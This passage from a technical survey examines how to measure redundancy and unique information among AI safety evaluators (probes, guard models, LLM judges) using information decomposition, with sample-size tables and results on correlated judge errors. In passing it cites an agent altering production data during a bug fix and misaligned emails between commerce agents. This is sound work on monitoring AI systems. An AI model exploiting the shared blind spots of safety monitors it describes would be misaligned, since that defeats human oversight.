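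Other datasets consist of agent trajectories, which are transcripts of an agent's messages and tool calls. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) compares probes with guard models (models trained to label content safe or unsafe) on six such datasets, including TraceSafe. In *ATBench* (2026), Li, Luo and colleagues generated 1,000 trajectories with language models and checked them all by hand. *RePolicy* (2026) tests a guard model on six datasets, including HINTBench and AgentHazard. In Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), 16 LLM judges scored the severity of failures in coding sessions from 1 to 10.

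The last column below gives the largest number of output levels for which the rarer label has at least $4R^2$ cases.

| Data | Items | Unsafe | Output levels that two evaluators can have |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SafeQA, all answers | 37,660 | 7,079 | 42 |
| C-SafeQA, plain questions only | 2,152 | 39 | 3 |
| TraceSafe | 2,250 | 1,080 | 16 |
| ATBench | 1,000 | 497 | 11 |
| HINTBench | 709 | 583 | 5 |
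| AgentHazard | 2,653 | 2,653 | none |
| Apollo Research's sessions | 2,904 | 45 at severity 10 | 3 |

By this count, most of the datasets can support five-point scores, and several can support ten-point scores. AgentHazard can't support any decomposition because every trajectory in it is unsafe, so the label has no entropy.

These numbers are upper limits on the usable sample size, because a probe's outputs look better than they should on the transcripts used to train it, which leaves only the held-out fraction of each dataset. Versions of the same benchmark can also differ in size. R-Judge originally had 569 records, but the version in *RePolicy* has 1,242.

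### When unsafe behaviour is rare

Benchmarks contain far more unsafe cases than ordinary use does. In the six datasets of *RePolicy*, 74 per cent of the trajectories are unsafe. In C-SafeQA, the share is 20 per cent for disguised questions and 1.8 per cent for plain ones.

The rule can mislead when the base rate is low. If 1 per cent of transcripts are unsafe, a sample of 32 has a 72 per cent chance of containing none. A sample of 1,000 comfortably meets the rule for two ten-point scores, but it contains only about ten unsafe transcripts to spread across 100 possible score combinations.

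The label's entropy at this base rate is 0.081 bits. The large-sample formula gives a bias of 0.071 bits for the joint information, which is almost as large, but the formula isn't reliable here because most combinations of scores will have no unsafe cases. A direct calculation for two random scorers gives an average plug-in estimate of about 0.034 bits, all of it bias. Subtracting the formula's value would therefore remove about twice the real bias. With no correction, random scores would appear to account for more than 40 per cent of the label's entropy.

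A low base rate also changes the true values. The table shows this for judges A and B from the earlier example, which each have a 10 per cent error rate and make errors independently.

| Base rate | Entropy of the label | One judge | Both judges | Added by judge B | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.531 | 0.742 | 0.211 | 0.320 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.211 | 0.331 | 0.120 | 0.091 |
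| 1% | 0.081 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.003 |

At a base rate of 1 per cent, each judge provides only about 0.025 bits. B now adds to A almost 90 per cent of the information it provides alone, up from 40 per cent in the balanced set, because most flags are false alarms and independent false alarms rarely coincide. Only 8 per cent of the transcripts that A flags are unsafe, compared with 45 per cent of those that both judges flag.

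Under Hi-Fi, the redundant share of the joint information falls from 43 per cent to 6 per cent. A developer who decomposed the balanced set could conclude that B largely duplicates A and drop B, even though B would be nearly as valuable as A in deployment.

### Enriched test sets and reweighting

The usual remedy is an enriched test set, in which the developer deliberately includes many unsafe transcripts and then corrects for having done so. Suppose that the set contains 500 unsafe and 500 safe transcripts. The developer calculates how often each combination of outputs occurs within each group, then weights the groups by the deployment base rate $\pi$:

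$$p(a,b,\text{unsafe}) = \pi\,p(a,b|\text{unsafe}), \qquad p(a,b,\text{safe}) = (1-\pi)\,p(a,b|\text{safe})$$

The decomposition uses these reweighted probabilities. Reweighting the balanced row of the table above to a base rate of 1 per cent gives exactly the bottom row.

Enrichment also reduces the bias. For two uninformative evaluators with $R$ levels each, $n_1$ unsafe and $n_0$ safe transcripts, the large-sample bias of the reweighted joint information is

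$$\frac{(R^2-1)\,\pi(1-\pi)}{2\ln 2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)$$

With ten-point scores, 500 transcripts of each kind and a base rate of 1 per cent, the bias is 0.003 bits, about a twelfth of the bias in the random sample with the same number of labelled transcripts.

The safe transcripts still matter, since they carry 99 per cent of the weight. A judge that raises no false alarms on 500 safe transcripts could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.6 per cent. If it catches 90 per cent of unsafe transcripts, all of its flags would be right at a rate of zero, giving 0.069 bits of information, but only 60 per cent would be right at a rate of 0.6 per cent, giving 0.055 bits. Adding ordinary safe transcripts is an easy way to narrow this range.

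The base rate may be uncertain. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that zero harmful outputs from 520 prompts are consistent with a rate of up to 0.57 per cent. The label's entropy could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.05 bits. Repeating the decomposition at several plausible base rates would show which conclusions hold at all of them.

Reweighting changes how much each group counts, but it can't make the transcripts within a group more realistic. It assumes that evaluators judge unsafe transcripts in the test set as they would judge unsafe transcripts in deployment, and likewise for safe ones. Both parts of this assumption are doubtful for existing data. Apollo Research inserted failures into real coding sessions, and notes that the distribution of those failures reflects its own choices. Li and colleagues warn against assuming that their synthetic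 trajectories have the same distribution as real ones. The safe answers in C-SafeQA all respond to risky questions, so false alarms on them are weak evidence about false alarms on everyday requests.

Reweighting also cannot recover cases that had no chance of selection. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), humans labelled only outputs that an automatic judge had already flagged, because labelling the rest would have been too inefficient. That is a reasonable way to study false alarms, but a decomposition also needs the unsafe outputs that the judge missed, including those that a second evaluator would have caught. A developer can avoid this problem by also labelling a random tenth of the outputs that the judge passed and counting each of them ten times.

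Importance sampling applies the same principle when the model generates outputs. The developer makes a rare behaviour more likely by a known factor, then reduces the weight of each case accordingly. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Wu and Hilton introduced such methods for language models in 2025. These methods could supply natural unsafe cases in place of planted ones, as long as a few cases do not carry most of the total weight.

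### Wrong and contested labels

A decomposition measures information about the recorded label, right or wrong. Error rates in safety labels vary widely:

- For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators reviewed prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset and agreed with the original safe/harmful label for 72.5 per cent of them. They changed 15.2 per cent from safe to harmful and 12.3 per cent from harmful to safe.
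- In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), the labels of an LLM judge differed from the original human labels for 13.6 per cent of items. The judge changed 748 items from non-hate to hate and only 270 in the other direction, which would also shift the base rate.
- The full audit of ATBench changed only 5 of 1,000 safe/unsafe labels. But it made 165 corrections to the labels for the cause, type and consequence of the failure. In a separate check, annotators matched the final label for the type of failure in only 67 per cent of cases.

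ATBench therefore provides much firmer ground for decomposing information about whether a trajectory is unsafe than about how it is unsafe.

Label errors also make evaluators look more alike than they are. If 10 per cent of the labels in the balanced set for judges A and B are wrong, both judges appear to fail on every mislabelled transcript that they both judge correctly. The share of transcripts on which both seem wrong rises from 1 per cent to 9 per cent, and the information that B adds appears to fall from 0.211 bits to 0.091. A developer could mistake bad labels for a shared blind spot. This worry is realistic, because *GLiGuard* (2026) manually reviews a guard model's errors and attributes a substantial share to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels.

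When unsafe transcripts are rare, even a few label errors matter. If 1 per cent of transcripts are unsafe and 0.5 per cent of labels are wrong, a third of the transcripts labelled "unsafe" are safe. Checking every "unsafe" label by hand is therefore a good use of limited reviewing time, although it won't find unsafe transcripts labelled "safe".

Sometimes there is no single correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies rating tasks in which a careful rater could find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. Standard validation makes raters choose one answer and combines their choices into a single label. In a toxicity task with five commercial models as judges, this approach selected a judge that performed 34 per cent worse than the one selected when the ambiguity was taken into account.

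Dropping contested items can distort the sample. In C-SafeQA, 365 of the 465 answers labelled "disputed" come from the two disguises that involve encoded text, so excluding them removes many of the cases in which judges have to decode something. Treating "disputed" as a third value of the target keeps these answers but raises the minimum sample for two yes/no evaluators from 32 to 48 items. ASSEBench, another set of agent trajectories, has both strict and lenient labels for ambiguous behaviour. Running the decomposition once with each would show whether a conclusion depends on which standard is used.

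### Labels from a related judge

When an evaluator shares the errors in the reference labels, it looks more informative than it is, and an independent evaluator looks less informative. Suppose the labels come from a third judge, C, who is wrong about 10 per cent of the transcripts, and judge A makes exactly the same mistakes. Judge B is just as accurate but errs independently. A provides a full bit of information about C's labels, while B provides 0.320 bits and adds nothing to A. A and B are equally informative about the truth, and B adds 0.211 bits to A.

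Real judges rarely match this closely, but related models do favour each other. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measures how much LLM judges favour models trained on data from a relative of the judge. The average bias score was 19.3 per cent when the data generator had inherited from the judge, 8.9 per cent when the two were from the same model series, and 2.8 per cent when they were from different series. Using different model families for labelling and judging therefore reduces the problem but may not remove it.

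Apollo Research calls this circularity the most important caveat of its study, in which language models produced the reference scores. It helps that the labelling models knew which failure had been inserted, whereas the judges did not, and that the researchers refined the labelling process until it matched their own view in 99 of 100 cases.

Yang and colleagues kept the four labelling models separate from the seven judges under test. Three models labelled each answer, and a fourth settled disagreements. Three experts then checked 20 per cent of the unanimous cases, 40 per cent of the two-to-one splits and 80 per cent of the three-way splits. This focuses human review on disagreements, but if all three models make the same mistake, it has an 80 per cent chance of escaping review. These mistakes are also the most likely to be shared by other language models. To measure shared blind spots among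 LLM judges, a developer also needs human labels for a random sample of the unanimous cases, and could base the decomposition on that sample alone.

### Items that share a template

Sample-size rules count independent cases, and benchmark items are often variations on a common template. Survey statisticians describe the loss with the design effect, which for clusters of $m$ items is

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

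where $\rho$ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In an example from Kaur, clusters of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so the prompts are worth less than a third of their number. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect.

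C-SafeQA's 37,660 answers derive from 269 points in a safety policy, with 140 answers for each point. The correlation among answers for the same point is unknown. If it were 0.01, the effective sample size would be about 16,000, and if it were 0.1, about 2,500. ATBench pairs safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, so its 1,000 trajectories may represent little more than 500 independent situations.

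The effect is visible in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), where a judge classified 12.58 per cent of 2,583 emails between AI agents as misaligned. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 8.88 to 16.61 per cent, three times as wide as it would be if the emails were independent. The emails therefore provide about as much information as 280 independent ones, of which about 36 would be misaligned. That is enough for two evaluators with yes/no or three-level outputs, although the raw count would suggest that up to nine levels were possible.

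Small correlations can matter when clusters are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares nine pairs of models on a general knowledge benchmark whose subject categories contain about 859 questions each. The median design effect was 1.88, but one pair had a correlation of about 0.04 and a design effect of 31.5. A developer therefore has to estimate the design effect from its own data.

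The effective sample size is only a rough guide to the bias of a PID, since the design effect describes variance. Like the bootstrap, the bias corrections should work with whole clusters, because shuffling labels among transcripts regardless of cluster can make the bias look too small.

The template used to disguise a question can also reveal the label. In C-SafeQA, 6 per cent of answers are unsafe when the question forbids the model to refuse, compared with 91 per cent when the task is to extract a phrase hidden in the first characters of a text. According to the published counts, the type of disguise alone provides 0.13 of the label's 0.72 bits for disguised questions. Two judges that recognised the disguise without understanding the answer would therefore share information about the label, and a PID would count it as redundancy. Running a separate PID for each type of disguise would prevent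 this, but some types have few cases of one label. The hidden-phrase task, for example, has 976 unsafe answers and 96 safe ones.

### Transcripts, repeated runs and models

The sample size $N$ also depends on what the label describes. It is the number of transcripts if the label records whether a transcript is unsafe, but the number of models if the label records whether a model is unsafe, for instance because it has a hidden goal, however many transcripts each model produces. C-SafeQA covers only four models. If two yes/no tests gave each of the four a different combination of results, the plug-in estimate would imply that the two tests together determine the label perfectly, whatever the labels were.

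With two yes/no evaluators, the analysis would need 32 reasonably independent models, about half of them unsafe. Variants of one base model form a cluster, just as prompts from one template do.

Treating repeated runs as independent causes a similar error. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the values that models express, has 225 short scenarios and 6,750 runs per model. Because repeated runs gave nearly identical results, counting them separately would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. Repeated ratings from one model also add little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten such ratings of the same item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

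Kaur argues that in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke unsafe behaviour, the unit is often the whole campaign. An expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each to the previous response has run one trial. Kaur also notes that the model card for Claude 2, Anthropic's language model from 2023, reports problems for 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers sampled five responses per prompt, so the rate per response is unknown. In a PID, both evaluators and the label must refer to the same unit, so researchers can't pair a judge's verdict on one response with a human label for the whole prompt.

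### How scores become categories

Ten-point scores usually need to be merged into fewer levels, and the choice of cutoffs can create or hide unique information. The high-threshold and low-threshold judges from earlier each had 0.189 bits of unique information under BROJA. Both could come from a single judge with a three-level score, cut above the middle level for the first and below it for the second. If all three levels were kept, the two would be identical, and their 0.5 bits of information would be entirely redundant.

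This can easily happen with LLM judges. Apollo Research found that some models give systematically higher severity scores than others. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug changed production data. The reference score was 8, and the judges' scores ranged from 2 to 7. Applying the same threshold to every judge would make these differences in scale look like differences in the information their scores contain.

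The equal-sized bins that Lorenz and colleagues used remove differences in scale but work badly when unsafe cases are rare. Suppose a score ranks transcripts perfectly and 1 per cent are unsafe. With ten equal-sized bins, all the unsafe transcripts fall into the top bin but make up only a tenth of that bin. The binned score then provides 0.034 of the available 0.081 bits. Fewer bins work better, with cuts placed near the top of the scale and chosen for each judge on separate data.

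The same question arises with intermediate verdicts. Qwen3Guard, one of the judges in C-SafeQA, can return "disputed". Counting this as "unsafe" instead of "safe" raises the share of unsafe answers it catches from 45 to 60 per cent, but also its false-alarm rate from 7 to 15 per cent. Keeping three levels avoids the choice, but requires 72 items instead of 32 if the other evaluator also has three levels.

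### From the test set to deployment

Evaluators can lose accuracy at different rates when the data change, which alters the decomposition. Jiao and Anderson trained their probes on data from all six benchmarks. On held-out trajectories from the same benchmarks, their best version reached an average macro-F1 score of 86.2, compared with 62.3 for the best guard model. (Macro-F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and averages the result over both labels.) When they excluded each benchmark from training before testing on it, the score fell to 65.7, compared with 61.1 for the guard model. In a PID based on the first test, the probe would probably have a great deal of unique information, much of which might be lost in a new setting.

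Test prompts can also differ greatly from real ones. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

Meeting a sample-size rule does not solve this problem, because more transcripts from the wrong distribution only make a wrong estimate more precise. A practical check is to run the decomposition separately on several benchmarks that no probe was trained on and see whether the pattern persists.

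### Suitable and unsuitable designs

A decomposition is most meaningful when two or three evaluators, each with a few output levels, have scored the same transcripts. For five-level scores from two evaluators, a good design has at least 100 safe and 100 unsafe transcripts, each from a different scenario. The labels come from people who have not seen the evaluators' outputs, or from failures the developer planted. Planted failures work well for testing whether two evaluators catch the same things, but they are of little use for estimating how much information the evaluators would provide in deployment.

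C-SafeQA is suitable for comparing pairs of yes/no judges, and perhaps for measuring the joint information of all seven. If the two-evaluator rule extends to seven judges, they need 1,024 answers, 512 of them unsafe. With a correlation of 0.1 within clusters, the dataset would be equivalent to about 2,500 independent answers, but about 475 of those would be unsafe, slightly fewer than needed. The results would apply to risky questions in Chinese and would depend on labels that come mostly from language models.

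The following designs can't support a useful decomposition without changes:

| Design | Problem | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random transcripts, 1% unsafe, ten-point scores | About ten unsafe cases for 100 combinations of scores | Add unsafe cases, reweight and use fewer levels |
| Two scores from 1 to 100 | At least 80,000 transcripts needed | Merge the scores into a few levels, with cuts chosen on other data |
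| Each evaluator scored a different batch | Shared errors are invisible | Run both on one batch |
| Humans labelled only flagged transcripts | Missed cases are absent | Label a random sample of the passes |
| One evaluator, or a close relative, supplied the labels | The result mostly measures agreement with that evaluator | Obtain human labels for a random sample |
| The label describes the model, and there are only a few models | $N$ is the number of models | Report the results for each model without a decomposition |

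## What has been measured on real panels of evaluators

No published study appears to have computed a PID with several safety evaluators as the sources and a safe/unsafe label as the target. The closest evidence comes from studies of how often LLM judges make the same mistakes, mostly on tasks unrelated to safety, and from PIDs of other things, such as questionnaire items and versions of a model.

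### Nine judges with about two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge the same items. The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common answer was the reference. The judges were wrong on 28 to 36 per cent of the 1,000 items.

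For each of the 36 pairs of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the two err on the same item only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always err together. The average was 0.391. The number of effective votes follows from the design effect, with $k$ judges in place of a cluster of test items and $\bar\phi$ for the average correlation:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

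The nine judges provide 9/4.13 = 2.18 effective votes, meaning that their average error varies roughly as much as that of 2.18 judges with uncorrelated errors. Five judges provide 1.96 effective votes. If new judges were as correlated as the existing ones, no panel could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes.

Kohli repeated the test on three other benchmarks. SNLI is another language inference set, AlphaNLI asks which of two hypotheses better explains a sequence of events, and RewardBench asks which of two AI responses is better. The last column gives the accuracy that a majority vote would reach if judges with the same error patterns voted independently.

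| Items | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Majority vote (%) | Best single judge (%) | Independent votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 |

The best judge beat the panel on three of the four sets and nearly tied with it on the fourth. Picking the best judge after seeing the reference labels slightly overstates its performance, but that is unlikely to explain the 6.5-point gap on SNLI. A developer without those labels wouldn't know which judge to pick.

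All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of these, compared with about 0.02 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. Rewording the prompt or changing the order of the options had almost no effect on the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a statistical model to estimate each judge's reliability, closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting.

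Some of the judges' shared errors may come from the reference labels. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, and there the nine judges may share a defensible minority reading that is counted as a shared error. This can't be the whole explanation, because the judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. They also had the fewest effective votes of the four benchmarks on RewardBench, where each item has a fixed correct answer.

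Kohli also estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human panels. This comparison probably favours the humans, because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing ten labels per item from the pooled human answers, which leaves out any habits that particular people share.

Of the four, only RewardBench has safety content. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), it covers chat, reasoning and safety, but Kohli's figure combines all its categories.

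### Thirty-two judges and three effective sizes

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested a larger panel of newer models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on the same three language inference benchmarks. By Kohli's formula, the 32 judges had 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, slightly fewer than the nine older judges had.

They also calculated two other effective sizes, which compare the panel with the full spread of human answers, not only the most common one. If 60 per cent of people choose one answer, 30 per cent another and 10 per cent the third, a good panel should split its votes similarly.

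The error-matched size is the number of randomly drawn human labels that would reproduce this spread as accurately as the panel does. On MNLI, the average squared distance from the true spread is 0.454 for one human label, 0.454/$m$ for $m$ labels, and 0.197 for the panel, so the panel's error-matched size is 0.454/0.197 = 2.30 labels. The diversity-matched size is the number of human labels that would depart from the spread in as many different ways as the judges do, however close the judges' average comes to it.

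| 32 judges | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| Error-matched size | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |
| Diversity-matched size | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 | 2.84 |

The same panel can therefore count as two judges or as six, depending on the question. Adding judges would not raise any of these counts much. If new judges resembled the old ones, even an unlimited number would raise the error-matched size on MNLI only from 2.30 to 2.39.

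The toxicity column is the closest any of these panels comes to a safety evaluation. It covers 1,000 online comments with 176,251 human votes on whether they are toxic. By the formula, 1.68 effective votes from 32 judges correspond to an average error correlation of about 0.58, well above the figure in any of Kohli's tests. The comparison is loose because the panel had different members and the comments were chosen to cover all levels of human disagreement, so many are borderline.

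Li and colleagues then looked for better small panels by starting with the five or seven most accurate judges and replacing up to two. On all four datasets and at both panel sizes, at least one set of replacements raised the diversity-matched size by 25 to 56 per cent and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The strongest judges evidently duplicated each other so much that swapping one for a weaker judge with different errors improved the panel.

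The gains in accuracy are weak evidence. An improvement of 0.1 points is one item in a thousand, and the search compared thousands of panels on the same items it used to score them. The gains in diversity are much larger and harder to attribute to chance, but a developer would still need to confirm them on new items.

### Shared errors across many models

Language models tend to make the same errors, and panels of judges seem to inherit this tendency. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 per cent on the second, compared with 13 and 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong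 answers, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

These percentages are not error correlations, and the measure would be uninformative for safe/unsafe labels. Two judges that both mislabel the same item must give it the same label, so every pair would score 100 per cent. The measure is more relevant to evaluators that have to name the kind of misconduct.

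Kim and colleagues also used single models as judges in place of the correct answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own company.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared models' written verdicts with probes that read the models' activations. Fifteen models from five families judged whether simple claims were true. Two written verdicts both accepted a false claim 13.3 per cent of the time, and two probes did so 9.1 per cent of the time. This improvement came entirely from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts (0.28 against 0.25).

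Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation of one type of probe from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, joint acceptance rose slightly. Kohli found even less benefit from mixing families. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

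Measuring shared errors normally requires reference labels, but Gorbett and colleagues show that a developer can find some shared errors without them. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models both accept both claims, they share an error. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true claim. The check finds those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, in which both models accept only the false claim. The check found between 5 and 78 per cent of shared errors, depending on how Gorbett and colleagues read the models.

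### From correlated errors to bits

An error correlation is not an amount of redundancy, but it is possible to work out what it implies for a simple case. Suppose that half of a set of transcripts are unsafe and that two judges each misclassify 30 per cent of the safe and 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, which is close to the error rates in Kohli's main test. Each judge alone provides 0.119 bits. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$ within each label, a formula that Gorbett and colleagues use gives the share of transcripts that both get wrong:

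$$0.3^2 + \rho \times 0.3 \times 0.7$$

The rest follows from the equations for joint information. The table includes the average correlation on MNLI (0.39) and the one implied by the toxicity data (0.58).

| Error correlation | Both wrong (%) | Joint information | Added by second judge | Hi-Fi redundancy | BROJA redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.219 | 0.100 | 0.019 | 0.119 |
| 0.39 | 17.2 | 0.164 | 0.045 | 0.074 | 0.119 |
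| 0.58 | 21.2 | 0.146 | 0.028 | 0.091 | 0.119 |
| 1 | 30.0 | 0.119 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

When the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.39, the second judge adds less than half as much as it would if their errors were independent. This appears as higher redundancy under Hi-Fi, while redundancy under BROJA again stays the same.

Error correlation and redundancy can differ sharply, as two extreme cases show. Two judges that flag every transcript have an error correlation of 1 over the balanced set, since both are wrong on the safe half and right on the rest. But their verdicts provide no information, so they have no redundancy under any non-negative measure. Two perfect judges have a full bit of redundancy, although they make no errors to correlate.

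The first case also shows why it matters whether a study calculates the correlation within each label or over all items. If two judges each raise false alarms on 50 per cent of safe transcripts and miss 10 per cent of unsafe ones, independently within each label, their errors still have a correlation of 0.19 over the whole set, only because both tend to flag too much. This shared tendency is not the main cause of the correlation in Kohli's data, since the correlation on items whose correct answer was "contradiction" was 0.482, higher than over all items.

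The number of effective votes doesn't determine how many bits a panel provides either. Suppose a hypothetical panel has nine judges, each with a 30 per cent error rate. All nine return the same verdict on a random 39.1 per cent of transcripts, and they err independently on the rest. Every pair then has an error correlation of 0.391, so the panel has 2.18 effective votes. Two independent judges would provide 0.22 bits, but this panel provides 0.43. Any disagreement shows that the judges reached their verdicts separately on that transcript, and an eight-to-one majority is then right 99.7 per cent of the time. Unanimous verdicts are right only 72 per cent of the time. In Kohli's panel, unanimous verdicts were the most reliable, but the effective-vote formula can't distinguish the two panels because it uses only pairwise error correlations.

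### Agreement on actual safety panels

Studies of real safety evaluators usually report agreement, which is even further from redundancy. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) applies three safety classifiers, LlamaGuard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard, to the same responses and uses Cohen's kappa to measure how well each pair agrees. Kappa is 0 when two classifiers agree as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compares several judges' verdicts on the same input and finds that they disagree more on some safety criteria than on others.

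Kappa counts agreement the same way whether both judges are right or both are wrong. The two judges above with a correlation of 0.39 agree on 74 per cent of the transcripts, which gives a kappa of 0.49. Two judges with 15 per cent error rates and independent errors have the same kappa. The second judge adds 0.045 bits in the first pair and 0.21 bits in the second.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* labels a response "unsafe" when at least two of the three classifiers flag it. This is a reasonable way to combine verdicts, but the label couldn't serve as the target of a PID because it is computed from those verdicts. If three judges flipped fair coins, each verdict would provide 0.19 bits about the majority, and any two together would provide 0.5 bits. The co-information between two verdicts and the majority would be −0.12 bits, so a PID would show synergy even though the verdicts were unrelated to safety.

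### Decompositions of other measurements

The published PID analysis closest to a safety evaluation audits unlearning, the attempt to remove particular information from a trained model. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026), the sources are the model's internal activations before and after unlearning, and the target is whether a text belongs to the set the model should forget. Information that only the original model provides counts as successfully removed. Redundant information is still present after unlearning, so redundancy here is a sign of failure.

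The estimate comes from two simple classifiers, one for each version of the model, which must predict the target while giving the same answers. The redundancy is what they can predict under that restriction. Goel and colleagues obtained these values for a Llama model trained on profiles of fictitious authors. "Forget quality" is a standard score based on the model's outputs, and the last column adds the two information values.

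| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Removed (bits) | Still present (bits) | Sum (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |

SimNPO and RMU look equally good when judged by their outputs, but SimNPO leaves almost twice as much information behind. As a check on the method, a model retrained from scratch without the texts had only 0.002 bits of redundancy. Across three model families, redundancy correlated at 0.45 to 0.71 with the success of attacks that try to recover the forgotten material, compared with 0.24 to 0.51 for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

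By the PID equations, the sum in the last column should equal the information in the original model, so it should be the same for every method. It ranges from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, so the individual values could be off by a tenth of a bit or more. The ranking of the methods is more believable, because the gap between the best and worst is larger than that and all three model families gave the same order. The estimator also gives a lower bound on redundancy, so a high value is evidence that unlearning failed, but a low one doesn't prove that it worked.

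It is also unclear how much the decomposition adds. If the unlearned model contains no information about the target that the original lacks, the redundancy equals the unlearned model's information about the target, which an ordinary probe could estimate without a PID.

The study closest in design to a panel of evaluators comes from document search. In *Revisiting RAG Retrievers*, Zheng, Kalaev and colleagues (2026) compared 13 retrieval methods, which select passages to help a language model answer a question. The target was a score for how well each passage supports the correct answer. They calculated co-information for pairs of methods, and the conditional mutual information that each method adds to all the others. Methods that use a graph of connections between passages overlapped heavily, while BM25, an old method that matches words, complemented them.

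This approach would transfer easily to safety evaluators, but it isn't a full PID. The quantity Zheng and colleagues call unique information also includes synergy.

In their study of depression symptoms, Hourican and colleagues did compute a full two-source decomposition, with a single questionnaire item as one source and the compressed remaining items as the other. They used MMI and two very large samples:

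| Sample | People | Redundancy | Unique to the remaining items | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | 154,291 | 51% | 42% | 6% |
| Chinese students | 24,292 | 45% | 47% | 8% |

Questionnaire items, like evaluators, are imperfect measures of one underlying condition. Designers chose the items to measure the same thing, so high redundancy is expected, and a panel of similar LLM judges might show it too. The evidence that synergy is low is fairly strong, since MMI gives the largest synergy of any non-negative measure and sampling bias tends to increase the estimate. The near absence of unique information for single items is expected under MMI.

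The same method gave a very different result for a 28-item empathy questionnaire. Synergy averaged 23 per cent and redundancy 18 per cent, and synergy was larger in 71 per cent of the pairs examined. Hourican and colleagues attribute this to the questionnaire's design, which covers four separate aspects of empathy. The same respondents' answers support this explanation, since redundancy was 29 per cent and synergy 16 per cent among items about a single aspect.

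But the study had only 1,973 respondents, and the paper reports that the synergy share depends on sample size. For two three-level items and a three-level target, the large-sample formula gives a bias of 0.006 bits in the joint information. The reported effect for the combination of aspects that most often favoured synergy is about the same size, so much of it could be bias.

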